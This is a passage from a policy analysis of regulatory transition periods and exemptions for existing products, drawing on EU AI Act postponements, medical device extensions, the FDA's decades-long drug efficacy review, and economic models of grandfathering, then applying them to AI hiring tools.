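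A fixed date puts pressure on everyone only if people believe it will hold. The amending regulation requires the Commission to publish guidelines on combining the Act with product safety laws by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for AI in products begin, and guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale by 2 September 2027. For the standards, the recitals only call for the Commission to ensure that support is ready "in due time". AI companies have no guarantee of the fifteen months' notice that car makers get for many specifications.

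In late November 2026, the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, asked for more openness about how standards bodies develop the AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness may improve the standards, but wider consultation also takes time, and little more than a year remains before hiring tools must comply.

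Assessors could again become a bottleneck. The regulation lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for eighteen months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. If these bodies have not been designated under the AI Act by then, manufacturers could have to wait for an assessment just when they need one.

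### The medical device extensions

Medical device manufacturers have already faced a transition to stricter rules. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 replaced older laws and demanded stronger clinical evidence, and many devices needed a new certificate from an independent assessor (a "notified body"). The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but devices with certificates under the old laws could stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest, provided their design and purpose did not change significantly.

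In April 2020 legislators postponed the regulation by a year because of the pandemic, but they left the 2024 limit for old certificates in place. By October 2022 the assessors clearly could not meet it. They had received about 8,000 applications and issued fewer than 2,000 certificates, while some 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in 2024. Hospitals risked losing devices with no known defect only because assessors had not had time to reassess them.

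In March 2023 the EU extended the limit to 31 December 2027 for devices in the highest risk class and most implants in the class below, and to 31 December 2028 for most others. It extended the deadlines under a companion law on diagnostic tests in 2022 and again in 2024, and the latest of these is now in December 2029.

To qualify for the 2023 extension, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by 26 September 2024, and its device had to present no unacceptable risk. A manufacturer that had not applied by the May deadline lost the right to keep selling. The applications showed the assessors which companies were waiting for review and which devices they would have to assess. The postponement of the AI Act's duties has no such condition, so a hiring-tool vendor gets the full sixteen months whether or not it has started work.

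The extension put companies that had complied early at a disadvantage. They had already paid for clinical studies and assessors' fees, while competitors with old certificates could keep selling for up to four and a half years beyond the original limit. New certificates last at most five years, so a manufacturer that obtained one in 2021 was due to renew it in 2026, before some of its competitors needed their first. The EU gave companies that complied early nothing comparable to NHTSA's credits. Companies therefore have less reason to comply early next time, and if enough of them wait, assessors will face another rush before the deadline.

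Still, the EU had few good options by 2023. If it had kept the 2024 deadline, the shortage of assessors would have harmed patients. Legislators made the avoidable mistake in 2017, when they set a date for manufacturers without any assurance that enough assessors would be designated in time.

### Delay to renegotiate a law

Colorado postponed its AI law because legislators could not agree on how to revise it. The state passed the law in May 2024, requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination from 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it applied. They failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025 and again in a special session that August, when they moved the date to 30 June 2026 and left the duties unchanged.

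Colorado's delay gave legislators, lobbyists and consumer groups more months to keep arguing about what the duties should be; companies were not waiting for a particular standard or assessor. A company can do little to prepare during such a delay, because the work it completes may not match the final law. Postponing a duty while its content is in dispute may still be better than enforcing it and changing it a few months later, but the duty can only take effect on the new date if the dispute is settled by then.

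Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that by delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, the EU mostly gave itself more time and left excessive demands in place. Consumer groups object to the delay because they want those demands to apply sooner. If Raposo is right that the demands are excessive, pressure for another postponement will continue even after the standards are finished.

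### Which dates held

Several of the AI Act's dates did not move, as the comparison by Cooley makes clear:

| Duty | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
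| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A company can meet most of the duties that kept their dates by itself, for example by stopping a banned practice or adding a notice to a chatbot. Stability control was similar, since manufacturers were already fitting it when NHTSA wrote the phase-in. The duties for high-risk AI and medical devices depended on standards bodies, governments or assessors, over which companies had little control. The data protection authorities recognised this difference. According to the EDPB and EDPS summary of their opinion, they accepted that some reasons for the delay were at least partly objective, but asked legislators to consider keeping the timetable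 for duties such as transparency.

The date for marking content moved less, and bargaining partly determined the new one. Providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them, and those with systems already on the market asked for time to add the marking. The Commission and the Council proposed six extra months and the Parliament three. They settled on four, which Cuatrecasas notes none of them had proposed, and the new date became 2 December 2026. Providers still had to build the feature, but they did not need to have it certified before using it.

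The rules for general-purpose models are a partial exception to this pattern, because they took effect on schedule even though the supporting document was late. A code of practice, meant to show developers how to comply, was due by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The law required developers to comply from August 2025 but did not allow the Commission to fine them until August 2026. This gave developers a year to adapt to the code without a postponement, so those that had prepared early did not see their competitors released from the duty.

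## Exempting old drugs from new tests, and the later review

The EU postponed its deadlines for medical devices but still expected old devices to meet the new rules eventually. In 1938, by contrast, the US Congress required new drugs to pass a safety review before sale but exempted drugs already on the market for as long as their labels made the same claims. In 1962 Congress also required evidence that a drug works, and told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, to review thousands of drugs already on sale. The FDA issued its latest decision in that review in May 2026, and five cases remain open.

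### The 1938 and 1962 exemptions

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs, but companies did not need approval to sell a drug. In 1937 an untested liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by passing the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required a company to send FDA evidence that a "new drug" was safe. If FDA did not intervene within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

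The Act exempted many existing drugs through its definition of "new drug". FDA's *Marketed Unapproved Drugs* (2011) explains that a drug that was on the market before the Act needs no approval if its labelling still makes the same claims about how to use it. Lawyers call this kind of exemption grandfathering. Drugs that experts generally recognised as safe were also exempt, and many companies decided for themselves that their products qualified. Others obtained an opinion from FDA that their product was not a new drug. FDA issued many of these opinions and revoked them all in 1968.

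Congress tightened the law in October 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative that women in other countries had taken for morning sickness, caused thousands of severe birth defects. Although thalidomide was a safety failure, the main new requirement was that companies supply "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Companies also had to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug.

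The 1962 exemption is narrower than the first. It frees a drug from the effectiveness requirement only, and only if neither its composition nor its labelling has changed since 1962. The drug must also have met three conditions on the day before the amendments took effect:

- companies were using or selling it commercially in the United States
- it was not a "new drug" under the law of the time, which in practice meant that experts generally recognised it as safe
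- no FDA approval covered it

Oddly, the last condition meant that a company whose drug had gone through FDA's safety review after 1938 now had to prove that the drug worked, while a company that had never applied might not have to.

FDA and the courts read both exemptions strictly. A company that claims an exemption has to prove that its drug qualifies, and FDA lists many differences that can defeat the claim, including a new formulation, strength, dosage form, use or group of patients. A manufacturer that sold a tablet in 1937 and now sells the same ingredient as an injection would probably have lost its exemption. FDA considers it unlikely that any prescription drug now on sale still qualifies.

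FDA's own records were less clear. Until 2016, its list of approved drugs referred to "pre-1938 drugs" such as phenobarbital tablets, according to a health department notice in the Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal. FDA also has no complete list of the drugs that companies sell without approval, so the status of an old product can stay uncertain until FDA challenges it.

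### How the review worked

The 1962 law required FDA to check the effectiveness of every drug it had approved for safety alone since 1938. About 4,000 of these were still on the market, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a set of historical posters. FDA called this review the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation.

Manufacturers had a grace period of two years, until October 1964. That year FDA ordered them to report on their approved drugs, but they did not comply, and their trade association challenged the order in court. The review got going only in 1966, when FDA had a new commissioner and hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess the evidence. Bryant (1972), in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman*, a federal judge's ruling on the review's delays, sets out most of the steps:

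1. Manufacturers sent in the best evidence they had for each drug. After several extensions, they had until July 1967.
2. Thirty panels of six experts, each covering one category of drugs, rated the claimed uses as effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. The Academy delivered 2,824 reports between October 1967 and April 1969.
3. FDA evaluated each report and published its own rating. In place of "ineffective" it wrote that a drug lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness.
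4. Manufacturers could then send more evidence. They had twelve months if the rating was "probably effective", six months if it was "possibly effective" and thirty days if the drug lacked substantial evidence.
5. If the evidence was still too weak, FDA gave notice that it meant to withdraw its approval. The manufacturer had thirty days to request a hearing and set out its data. FDA could refuse the hearing if the data were plainly insufficient.
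6. FDA published a final decision. If it judged the drug effective, the manufacturer needed FDA to approve a supplement to its original application. If not, the manufacturer had to stop selling the drug.

The drug stayed on sale throughout. A manufacturer with a weak product therefore had every reason to use all the time it could get.

### How many drugs failed

Accounts of the review give different failure rates because they count different things. The panels covered about 3,400 formulations with some 16,000 approved uses. According to FDA's posters, only 12% of the drugs, or around 400, were effective for everything their makers claimed. Of the uses, 40% were rated less than "effective", including those rated "probably effective". An FDA history page gives the figure as nearly 40% of products not being effective, which seems to confuse products with uses.

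Manufacturers then submitted more data, and FDA designed new trials where it needed them. FDA eventually found about one-third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 ineffective. If that share applies to the 3,400 formulations, roughly 1,100 products were ineffective. The one-third figure presumably excludes drugs that lost only some of their claims.

"Ineffective" is also a technical term here, covering both drugs that had done no better than a placebo in a good trial and drugs that nobody had ever tested properly. Some of the 1,100 may therefore have helped patients, but neither doctors nor FDA had reliable evidence that they did.

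### Copies of approved drugs

The 3,400 formulations were less than half of the drugs affected. Between 1938 and 1962, FDA let companies sell products "identical, related or similar" to an approved drug without applying for approval themselves. According to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the copies that came onto the market outnumbered the drugs the panels had to assess.

FDA decided that each finding would also apply to copies of the drug. If the original failed, every copy had to leave the market too. If it passed, the maker of each copy still needed its own approval, usually through a shortened application. One review could therefore settle the status of dozens of products, and a company could not avoid a finding by selling the same substance under another name.

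Manufacturers fought this in court, arguing that a copy without an approval of its own qualified for the 1962 exemption. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1973, in *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger*, and held that the original drug's approval also covered its copies. After that, the exemption could apply only to drugs that had been on sale before 1962, that experts generally recognised as safe, and that were neither approved nor copies of an approved drug. In a companion case, the court ruled that companies could not rely on experts' general recognition that a drug was effective unless there was substantial evidence that it worked.

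While a drug's case was open, FDA also treated a new formulation of it as a new drug, which needed full approval before sale. This closed a loophole, but it also meant that a manufacturer could sell an unproven old formula for years yet needed new studies to replace it with a better one.

### The lawsuit over delays

By December 1970, twenty months after the Academy's last report, FDA had published fewer than half of its ratings. The American Public Health Association, which represents public health professionals, had sued to speed up the review. FDA told the court that it expected to publish all the ratings by July 1971, but in February 1972 it still had 814 reports to evaluate.

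FDA argued that its published ratings were not formal findings and so did not oblige it to withdraw approvals, and that it could choose which cases to pursue. Bryant disagreed, because under the law the government "shall" withdraw approval when it finds no substantial evidence of effectiveness. For many drugs, the manufacturer had let the thirty days pass without requesting a hearing, yet FDA had left the drug on the market. Some manufacturers that did request hearings had been waiting a year and a half.

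Judge Bryant accepted that companies needed time to test their products. But Congress had considered this in 1962 and allowed two years, and FDA had no right to extend the period "far beyond that envisioned by the statute". The court decided to set a deadline for FDA to finish its evaluations. Bryant left FDA its discretion over emergency suspensions because there was not enough evidence that the agency had abused it.

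By 1984 FDA had completed 98% of the programme, so pressure from the court probably helped. But this was twenty-two years after the law passed, and the hardest cases were still unresolved.

### Fifty years for one hormone treatment

One of these cases concerned pills that combined oestrogen with an androgen, a male hormone. Doctors prescribed them for menopausal symptoms such as hot flushes when oestrogen alone had not helped. FDA offered manufacturers a hearing on drugs of this type in September 1976, in the notice *Certain Drugs Containing Fluoxymesterone and Ethinyl Estradiol* (1976), and offered another in April 2003.

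Two companies, Syntho and Solvay, requested hearings in 2003. Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026) reports that in January 2011 FDA asked Abbott, which had bought Solvay, whether it still wanted a hearing, and that Abbott withdrew its request five months later. FDA asked Syntho the same question in 2011 and again in June 2025, and Syntho withdrew its request on 1 August 2025. FDA published its final decision in May 2026, to take effect thirty days later. By late August it had postponed that date twice, according to the title of a notice listed in ModernAction's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* (2026).

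While the case was open, FDA refused to accept applications for generic versions of the pills, so the companies that had drawn out the case were also protected from new competitors. In the Lachman article, a consultant who used to work at FDA recalls struggling to explain why two firms could sell the products when others could not.

FDA still has open cases on Donnatal (a barbiturate combined with drugs against spasms), its long-acting version, long-acting nitroglycerin capsules, amphetamines, and Cetacaine (a local anaesthetic). Under its policy, all of these may stay on sale until it decides.

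### What might have shortened the review

Congress set a deadline, but a manufacturer lost nothing by missing it. After October 1964, its drug stayed on sale until FDA had found the evidence inadequate and offered a hearing. If approval had lapsed unless the company had submitted adequate studies, companies would have wanted FDA to work quickly rather than slowly.

Automatic withdrawal would also have taken useful medicines away from patients. About two-thirds of the drugs eventually passed the review, but in 1964 many of them had no modern trials supporting them. A company that expected little more profit from an old drug might have let its approval lapse instead of paying for a study.

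FDA later took an intermediate approach with levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that companies had been selling without approval. In 1997 it declared the tablets new drugs and gave manufacturers three years to obtain approval. They could keep selling in the meantime because patients needed the drug and had no adequate substitute. FDA then extended the deadline by a year, a short delay compared with the oestrogen case.

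A larger budget would have helped most in the later steps. The outside experts finished their work in less than three years. FDA then took longer than that to evaluate their reports, and far longer to resolve the disputes. More lawyers and hearing officers could have shortened the wait, as could a rule that hearing requests expire unless companies renew them every year. Judging by Syntho's reply in 2025, some companies would have dropped their requests as soon as they had to confirm that they still wanted a hearing.

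To save work, FDA took medicines sold without a prescription out of the main review in 1972 and began assessing whole classes, such as antacids, instead of individual products. It set out the permitted ingredients, claims and labels for each class, and any product that matched could be sold without its own approval. Bryant worried that this would cause more delay, especially since the Academy had judged only a quarter of these medicines effective. By 2011, FDA had final rules for most of them, but not all.

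### Drugs that the review did not cover

The review dealt with approved drugs and their copies. Many other medicines had entered the market before 1962 without approval, and for years FDA left them and their copies alone. In 1983 doctors began to link one of these unapproved products, an injectable vitamin E called E-Ferol, to severe reactions in about 100 premature babies, 40 of whom died. The next year a congressional committee complained that thousands of drugs were on sale without approval, and FDA extended its enforcement policy to all of them.

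FDA still estimated in 2011 that companies were illegally selling as many as several thousand unapproved products. It could not act against all of them at once, so in 2006 it had started what became known as the Unapproved Drugs Initiative, which gave priority to drugs that were dangerous, fraudulent or without evidence of effectiveness. To encourage companies to seek approval, FDA would normally wait about a year after one company obtained approval for an old drug, then act against the other companies' unapproved versions.

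If a second company gets approval *t* years after the first, and the grace period lasts *g* years, the first company has the market to itself for *t* − *g* years. In FDA's example, the second approval comes after two years and the grace period lasts one, so the first company has one year without competition. In 2011 FDA added a rule that unapproved drugs that came onto the market after 19 September of that year would get no grace period.

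Researchers from Yale and the University of Utah followed 34 drugs under the initiative between 2006 and 2015. The Federal Register notice summarises their results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median change in wholesale price (26 drugs with data) | 37% increase |
| Drugs that went into shortage | 24 of 34 |
| Median length of shortage | 217 days |
| Approvals supported by new clinical trials | 2 of 19 |

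This was an observational study, so some of the price rises and shortages may have had other causes. But other causes can't easily explain the last row. For the other seventeen approvals, companies relied on reviews of existing literature and on tests showing that their products matched older ones. FDA reviewed these drugs, but doctors learned little new about whether they worked.

The health department cited the study when it ended the initiative in November 2020. The next administration withdrew that decision in May 2021. FDA still tolerates some unapproved drugs while it works out how to replace them. In March 2026, FDA (2026) told makers of animal-derived thyroid products that it would give patients time to switch to approved drugs, and promised draft guidance before August. *FDA punts on ADT for now*, a report by the pharmacy trade group APC, describes the guidance as still unfinished.

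### The price of testing colchicine

Colchicine, a plant extract, is one of the oldest treatments for gout, and American companies sold it as a cheap tablet for decades without approval. In 2009 FDA approved Colcrys, a version made by URL Pharma. The company had run a randomised trial with about 185 gout patients, in which a low dose relieved an attack about as well as the much higher dose that doctors had traditionally used, and caused far less diarrhoea. FDA also warned about dangerous interactions with other medicines, including a common antibiotic.

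In return, URL Pharma received three years of exclusive rights to colchicine for treating gout attacks, and seven years for a rare inherited fever. These rights came from general drug law, separate from any head start under the initiative. In 2010 FDA told companies to stop making unapproved colchicine tablets.

Kaiser Health News reported in December 2009 that the approved drug cost about $4.50 a tablet, nearly fifty times as much as the unapproved version. That puts the old price at about nine cents. A patient taking two tablets a day to prevent attacks would have seen the annual cost rise from about $66 to almost $3,300. The Federal Register notice quotes the article.

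Aaron Kesselheim and Daniel Solomon wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010 that they saw "no evidence of any meaningful improvement to the public health". That may be too harsh, since a safer dose is worth having. But the trial was small and short, and a public agency could have paid for it and published the result without giving one company control of the market.

### Medical devices on sale before 1976

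Congress began to require approval for high-risk medical devices on 28 May 1976. As it had with drugs, Congress let existing products stay on sale, and FDA was to call for evidence on the high-risk ones later, one type at a time.

But Congress also let companies use the old devices to bring new ones to market. A company could sell a new device without full approval if it showed "substantial equivalence" to one on sale before the amendments. Under the definition Congress adopted in 1990, the new device must have the same intended use as the older one. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

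A device cleared in this way can serve as the comparison for the next one. A 2005 implant might therefore have been cleared by comparison with a 1995 implant, which was compared with one from 1985, and so on back to a product that nobody had ever had to prove safe. Small changes at each step can add up to a very different device. In the drug review, by contrast, copies had to face the same test as the original.

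The route is much quicker than full approval. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a claim of substantial equivalence and 1,200 hours on a full application. Defenders of the route argue that most devices change gradually and that a full trial for every new version would delay useful improvements. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, nevertheless recommended replacing the route, reasoning that a comparison with an old device cannot establish safety if nobody has assessed the old device.

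Artificial hips with metal balls and metal sockets show the danger. In 2005 FDA cleared one, DePuy's ASR XL, without a clinical trial. Researchers later traced its ancestry back through nearly a hundred earlier devices to metal hips from before 1976 that surgeons had since abandoned. In 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received ASR hips, DePuy recalled them because too many had to be replaced within a few years. FDA did not require full approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016, forty years after the amendments.

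## The economics of exempting existing products

The exemptions for old drugs and devices spared their makers the cost of new tests, which gave companies a reason to keep selling the old products. Economists have studied this effect mainly in cars and power stations. When a stricter rule applies only to new products, it makes them more expensive, so owners keep old ones longer. Total harm can then rise for some years even though every new product is safer.

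### Why owners keep old products

Howard Gruenspecht's *Differentiated Regulation* (1982) analysed how emission standards for new cars keep old cars in use. The standards raise the price of new cars, so some buyers turn to used cars, which raises used-car prices too. Owners then repair old cars that they would otherwise have scrapped. Stavins (2005) surveyed research on rules that differ by product age in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*. He explains that scrapping a car pays when the repair costs more than the car's value in working order minus its scrap value.

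Suppose an old car would be worth $1,500 in working order and $200 as scrap, and needs a repair costing $1,400. The repair would add only $1,300 to its value, so the owner scraps it. If a new standard raises the car's working value to $1,700, the repair adds $1,500 and the car stays on the road.

Gruenspecht estimated how strongly car sales and scrapping respond to prices, then applied the results to the American standards of 1981. According to Stavins, Gruenspecht calculated that the standards would cut sales of new cars by 2% to 5% over five years. For the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1% higher than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions would fall throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions would be 4.5% lower and hydrocarbon emissions 15% lower. The paper appeared a year after the standards, so most of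 these figures were projections.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 old systems are in use and each causes 10 units of harm a year. A replacement causes 4 units a year, and owners replace 20 systems at the start of each year. A new rule exempts the old systems and cuts the harm from each replacement to 2 units. The rule also makes replacements more expensive, so owners replace only 12 systems a year.

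| Year | Yearly harm, no rule | Yearly harm, with rule | Total so far, no rule | Total so far, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 880 | 904 | 880 | 904 |
| 3 | 640 | 712 | 2,280 | 2,424 |
| 5 | 400 | 520 | 3,200 | 3,560 |
| 7 | 400 | 328 | 4,000 | 4,312 |
| 8 | 400 | 232 | 4,400 | 4,544 |
| 9 | 400 | 200 | 4,800 | 4,744 |

Yearly harm is higher with the rule than without it until year seven, when it becomes lower. Cumulative harm is the same with or without the rule in year nine. From then on, the rule prevents 200 units of harm a year.

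The result depends mostly on how far the rule slows replacement:

| Replacements a year with the rule | Harm in year one | First year with less harm than without the rule | Year in which the total breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 872 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 888 | 6 | 7 |
| 12 | 904 | 7 | 9 |
| 8 | 936 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 | 960 | 16 | 32 |

Each replacement removes 6 units of harm without the rule and 8 with it, so twenty replacements without the rule remove as much harm as fifteen with it. The rule therefore reduces harm from the start if owners still replace more than fifteen systems a year. In general, if an old system causes *H* units of harm, an unregulated replacement *N* and a regulated one *R*, the rule reduces harm from the start only if the replacement rate stays above (*H* − *N*) / (*H* − *R*) of its former level, which is 75% here.

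The normal speed of replacement matters too. If owners would otherwise replace all 100 systems in a year and the rule slows this to 60, the total breaks even in year two. If the rule instead slows replacement from two a year to 1.2, it breaks even in year 92. Stavins therefore expects the worst results for long-lived products such as power stations and buildings. Slower replacement can make the total worse than having no rule only if unregulated replacements would cause less harm than the old systems' 10 units.

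### Evidence from power stations

In 1977 the US Congress set strict limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired boilers and exempted existing ones unless their owners substantially modified them. In practice, a new boiler needed a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas. Installing one on a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million, according to the working paper *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). Legislators expected the old boilers to close within about thirty years of being built, but more than 40% of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018.

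Old boilers might have lasted that long even without the exemption, so the researchers compared exempt boilers with regulated ones. They controlled for age, size, location, type of owner and other sulphur rules, using a new dataset of state rules going back to 1970. The federal limits took effect at different dates for boilers of different sizes and uses, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age.

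The published version of *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. That implies a chance of about 4% without the exemption and 1.6% with it. If those rates held, 72% of exempt boilers would still be running after twenty years, compared with 44% of non-exempt boilers. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year.

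The researchers put the damage from the additional sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. This figure is much less certain than the effect on retirement, since the working paper had estimated up to $65 billion for 1998. Other studies have had mixed results. Stavins describes one that found regulation raised the average age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Bialek and colleagues cite another that found no significant link between the exemption and the age of printing and paint factories. The evidence that exemptions delay retirement is therefore strong for coal boilers, but it doesn't show that total emissions were higher than they would have been with no rule.

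*Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) argues that owners keep exempt plants even longer if they are allowed to modernise them without meeting the new standards. For example, court documents show that by the late 1980s, some of the power company Duke Energy's exempt plants were often or always out of service. Duke kept them and replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

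### The case for exemptions

Fitting a safety device to an existing factory usually costs more than designing it into a new one, and it reduces risk less if the factory already has an older device. Shavell (2008) bases the economic case for exemptions on these two facts in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*.

In one of Shavell's examples, a factory's device keeps the risk of an accident at 7%, and an accident would cause $700,000 of harm. A better device costs $20,000 and cuts the risk to 5%. Replacing the old device would prevent 2% × $700,000 = $14,000 of expected harm, less than the $20,000 cost, so the factory should keep the old device. A new factory has no old device and should install the better one.

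If an accident would cause $900,000 of harm, and a device costing $22,000 would cut the risk to 4%, replacement prevents $27,000 of expected harm and is worth the money. But if removing the old device and altering the building costs another $8,000, the total comes to $30,000 and the exemption makes sense again. In general, an exemption saves money overall when

*c* + *t* > (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *h*

where *c* is the price of the new device, *t* the cost of refitting, *p*₀ and *p*₁ the risks with the old and new devices, and *h* the harm from an accident.

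The argument applies only to precautions that last. If a new rule requires factories to inspect their tanks for leaks more often, an old factory can do so as cheaply as a new one, so Shavell sees no reason to exempt it.

Supporters of exemptions also appeal to fairness. According to Hsu (2006), supporters of the 1977 exemption argued that a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that democratic governments should not change the rules after people have acted on them. But a company that builds a new plant may find it just as unfair to compete with exempt plants.

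Exemptions also make rules easier to pass. Existing owners know what they stand to lose and can organise, as California motorists did in the 1960s when they fought off requirements to refit their cars with emission controls, while people who will buy cars ten years later can't. Stavins adds that established companies may welcome strict rules for new plants because such rules keep out competitors. An exemption may still be worth accepting if the only politically possible alternative is no rule. In the worked example, the rule with an exemption does better than no rule after nine years.

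Finally, an exemption can keep an essential service running, as the EU's extensions for old medical devices did for hospitals.

### What companies expect

An exemption also affects what companies build before the law changes, if they expect to get it. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues on this basis that governments should usually leave companies to bear the cost of legal change, as they bear other business risks. Kaplow (2003) restates the argument in *Transition Policy* by comparing relief from new laws with disaster relief. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on land that floods, and companies shielded from new safety rules likewise invest too much in products that may turn out to be dangerous.

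Suppose a vendor can build a hiring tool for €10 million, or spend €11 million on a design that would also meet a stricter rule under discussion. Refitting the cheaper design later would cost €4 million. Without an exemption, the €11 million design saves money on average if the rule has more than a 25% chance of being adopted, because the expected refitting cost is then more than the extra €1 million. If the vendor expects an exemption, the cheaper design costs less however likely the rule is.

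Kaplow also rejects the argument from expectations as circular. Companies can reasonably expect exemptions only if governments usually grant them, so those expectations can't determine whether governments should grant them.

This reasoning assumes that the new rule is good and that companies can cope with the risk. Kaplow notes that large companies have many shareholders, who can spread their money across other investments. A small vendor with one product has no such protection, and insurance is unlikely to help. In a later article, *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, Shavell argues that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable because a new law affects many companies at once. Masur and Nash (2010) conclude that private insurers cannot price the risk and that any relief has to come from government.

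Shavell objects that Kaplow's conclusion holds only where companies pay for all the harm they cause. Each company then has reason to refit exactly when refitting costs less than the harm it would prevent. Most safety rules instead prescribe a standard, and applying it to everyone would force some companies to refit even when that costs more than the harm prevented.

Shavell and Kaplow can both be right, because Shavell's examples start after a factory is built and Kaplow's start before. An exemption should do little harm if companies could not have predicted the rule. It does more harm if legislators announce the rule and the exemption years ahead, because companies can then deliberately build to the old standard.

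### Limited exemptions

Legislators can avoid many wasteful refits without exempting old products forever, most simply by setting a time limit. As a plant ages, it needs more repairs, so keeping it saves less money. In the worked example, suppose the exemption ends after year five and owners then replace all 40 remaining old systems. Harm in year six is 200 units instead of 424, and the total breaks even in year seven instead of year nine. But owners have to pay for 40 replacements at once.

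A limit on an exemption is probably easier to include at the start than to add later. *Billboards and Big Utilities*, a note in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes two Senate bills from 1998, neither of which Congress passed, that would have made exempt power stations meet the newer standards. One of the bills would have required this within ten years.

An exemption can also end when the owner modifies the product. If a factory is closing for renovation anyway, fitting a new device takes little extra work. When renovation cuts the refitting cost in Shavell's example from $8,000 to $1,000, the total cost falls to $23,000, less than the $27,000 of harm the new device prevents. But owners may put off improvements to keep the exemption. Stavins notes that even an upgrade that saves fuel can end a power station's exemption, because the station may then run more and emit more in total. *Enforcement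 of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a study of coal plants, found some evidence that owners invested less in old plants when they risked losing the exemption.

Regulators can also let old products stay in use but charge their owners for the harm. If the fee equals the expected harm, the factory in the $700,000 example would save $14,000 in fees by buying the $20,000 device, so it would keep the old one. In the $900,000 example without refitting costs, it would save $27,000 by spending $22,000, so it would replace the old device. The regulator does not need to know what refitting costs, but it must measure the harm, which is hard even for cars. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, a paper on vehicle emission standards, notes that roadside sensors are inaccurate for individual vehicles and that drivers find ways around scheduled tests. For power stations, Stavins suggests a cap on total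 pollution with tradable allowances, which gives old and new plants the same reason to cut emissions.

Governments can also pay owners to give up old products. Gruenspecht found that paying $250 for each fifteen-year-old car scrapped would lead to lower emissions than either the new-car standards alone or no standards. Kaplow prefers compensation to an exemption that gives companies the same relief, because with compensation the harmful product leaves the market. Kaplow ranks delaying the whole rule below both, because companies can keep making new products to the old standard during the delay. But companies that expect compensation have as little reason to prepare as those that expect an exemption. The government may also pay for replacements that would have happened anyway. In the worked example, it might have to pay for all 20 replacements a year to raise the number from 12 back to 20.

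### How far this applies to AI

These studies cover cars, factories and power stations, so their application to AI is inference.

Hosted models are closest to the case in which owners replace everything within a year. A developer might hold back a safer successor to avoid the new rule, but strong competitive pressure to release it is likely to keep any delay short. The argument for exempting hosted models is also weaker, at least where the developer can add a safeguard once for all its customers.

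Software built into an organisation's work is more like a power station. An employer may have connected a hiring tool to its staff records, trained recruiters to use it and written procedures around it. Shavell counts training and procedures among the lasting investments that new rules can waste. Software also doesn't wear out like a boiler, so rising repair costs may never force the employer to replace it, although the vendor can end support.

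If an exemption covers a software product as a whole rather than each copy, the number of exempt systems can grow, because a vendor can supply the old software to new customers at almost no cost. Exempt power stations don't pose this problem, since nobody can build another boiler from 1970. In the worked example, ten extra copies of the old system would add 100 units of harm a year, more than the 96 units that the twelve regulated replacements remove in the first year.

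The assumption that new products are safer even without a rule is also less certain for AI. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but do more damage when someone misuses it. If each unregulated replacement in the example caused 12 units of harm instead of 4, harm without the rule would rise to 1,040 units in the first year, and slowing replacement would reduce it.

The case for an exemption is also stronger for some duties than for others. Retraining a model to meet a new accuracy requirement resembles refitting a factory. Having a person check rejected applications is continuing work, like inspecting tanks, and costs about the same for old and new tools. Kaplow's objection applies strongly to tools designed now, because a vendor starting work in late 2026 already knows what duties the EU plans to apply from December 2027.

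## How AI laws treat systems already on the market

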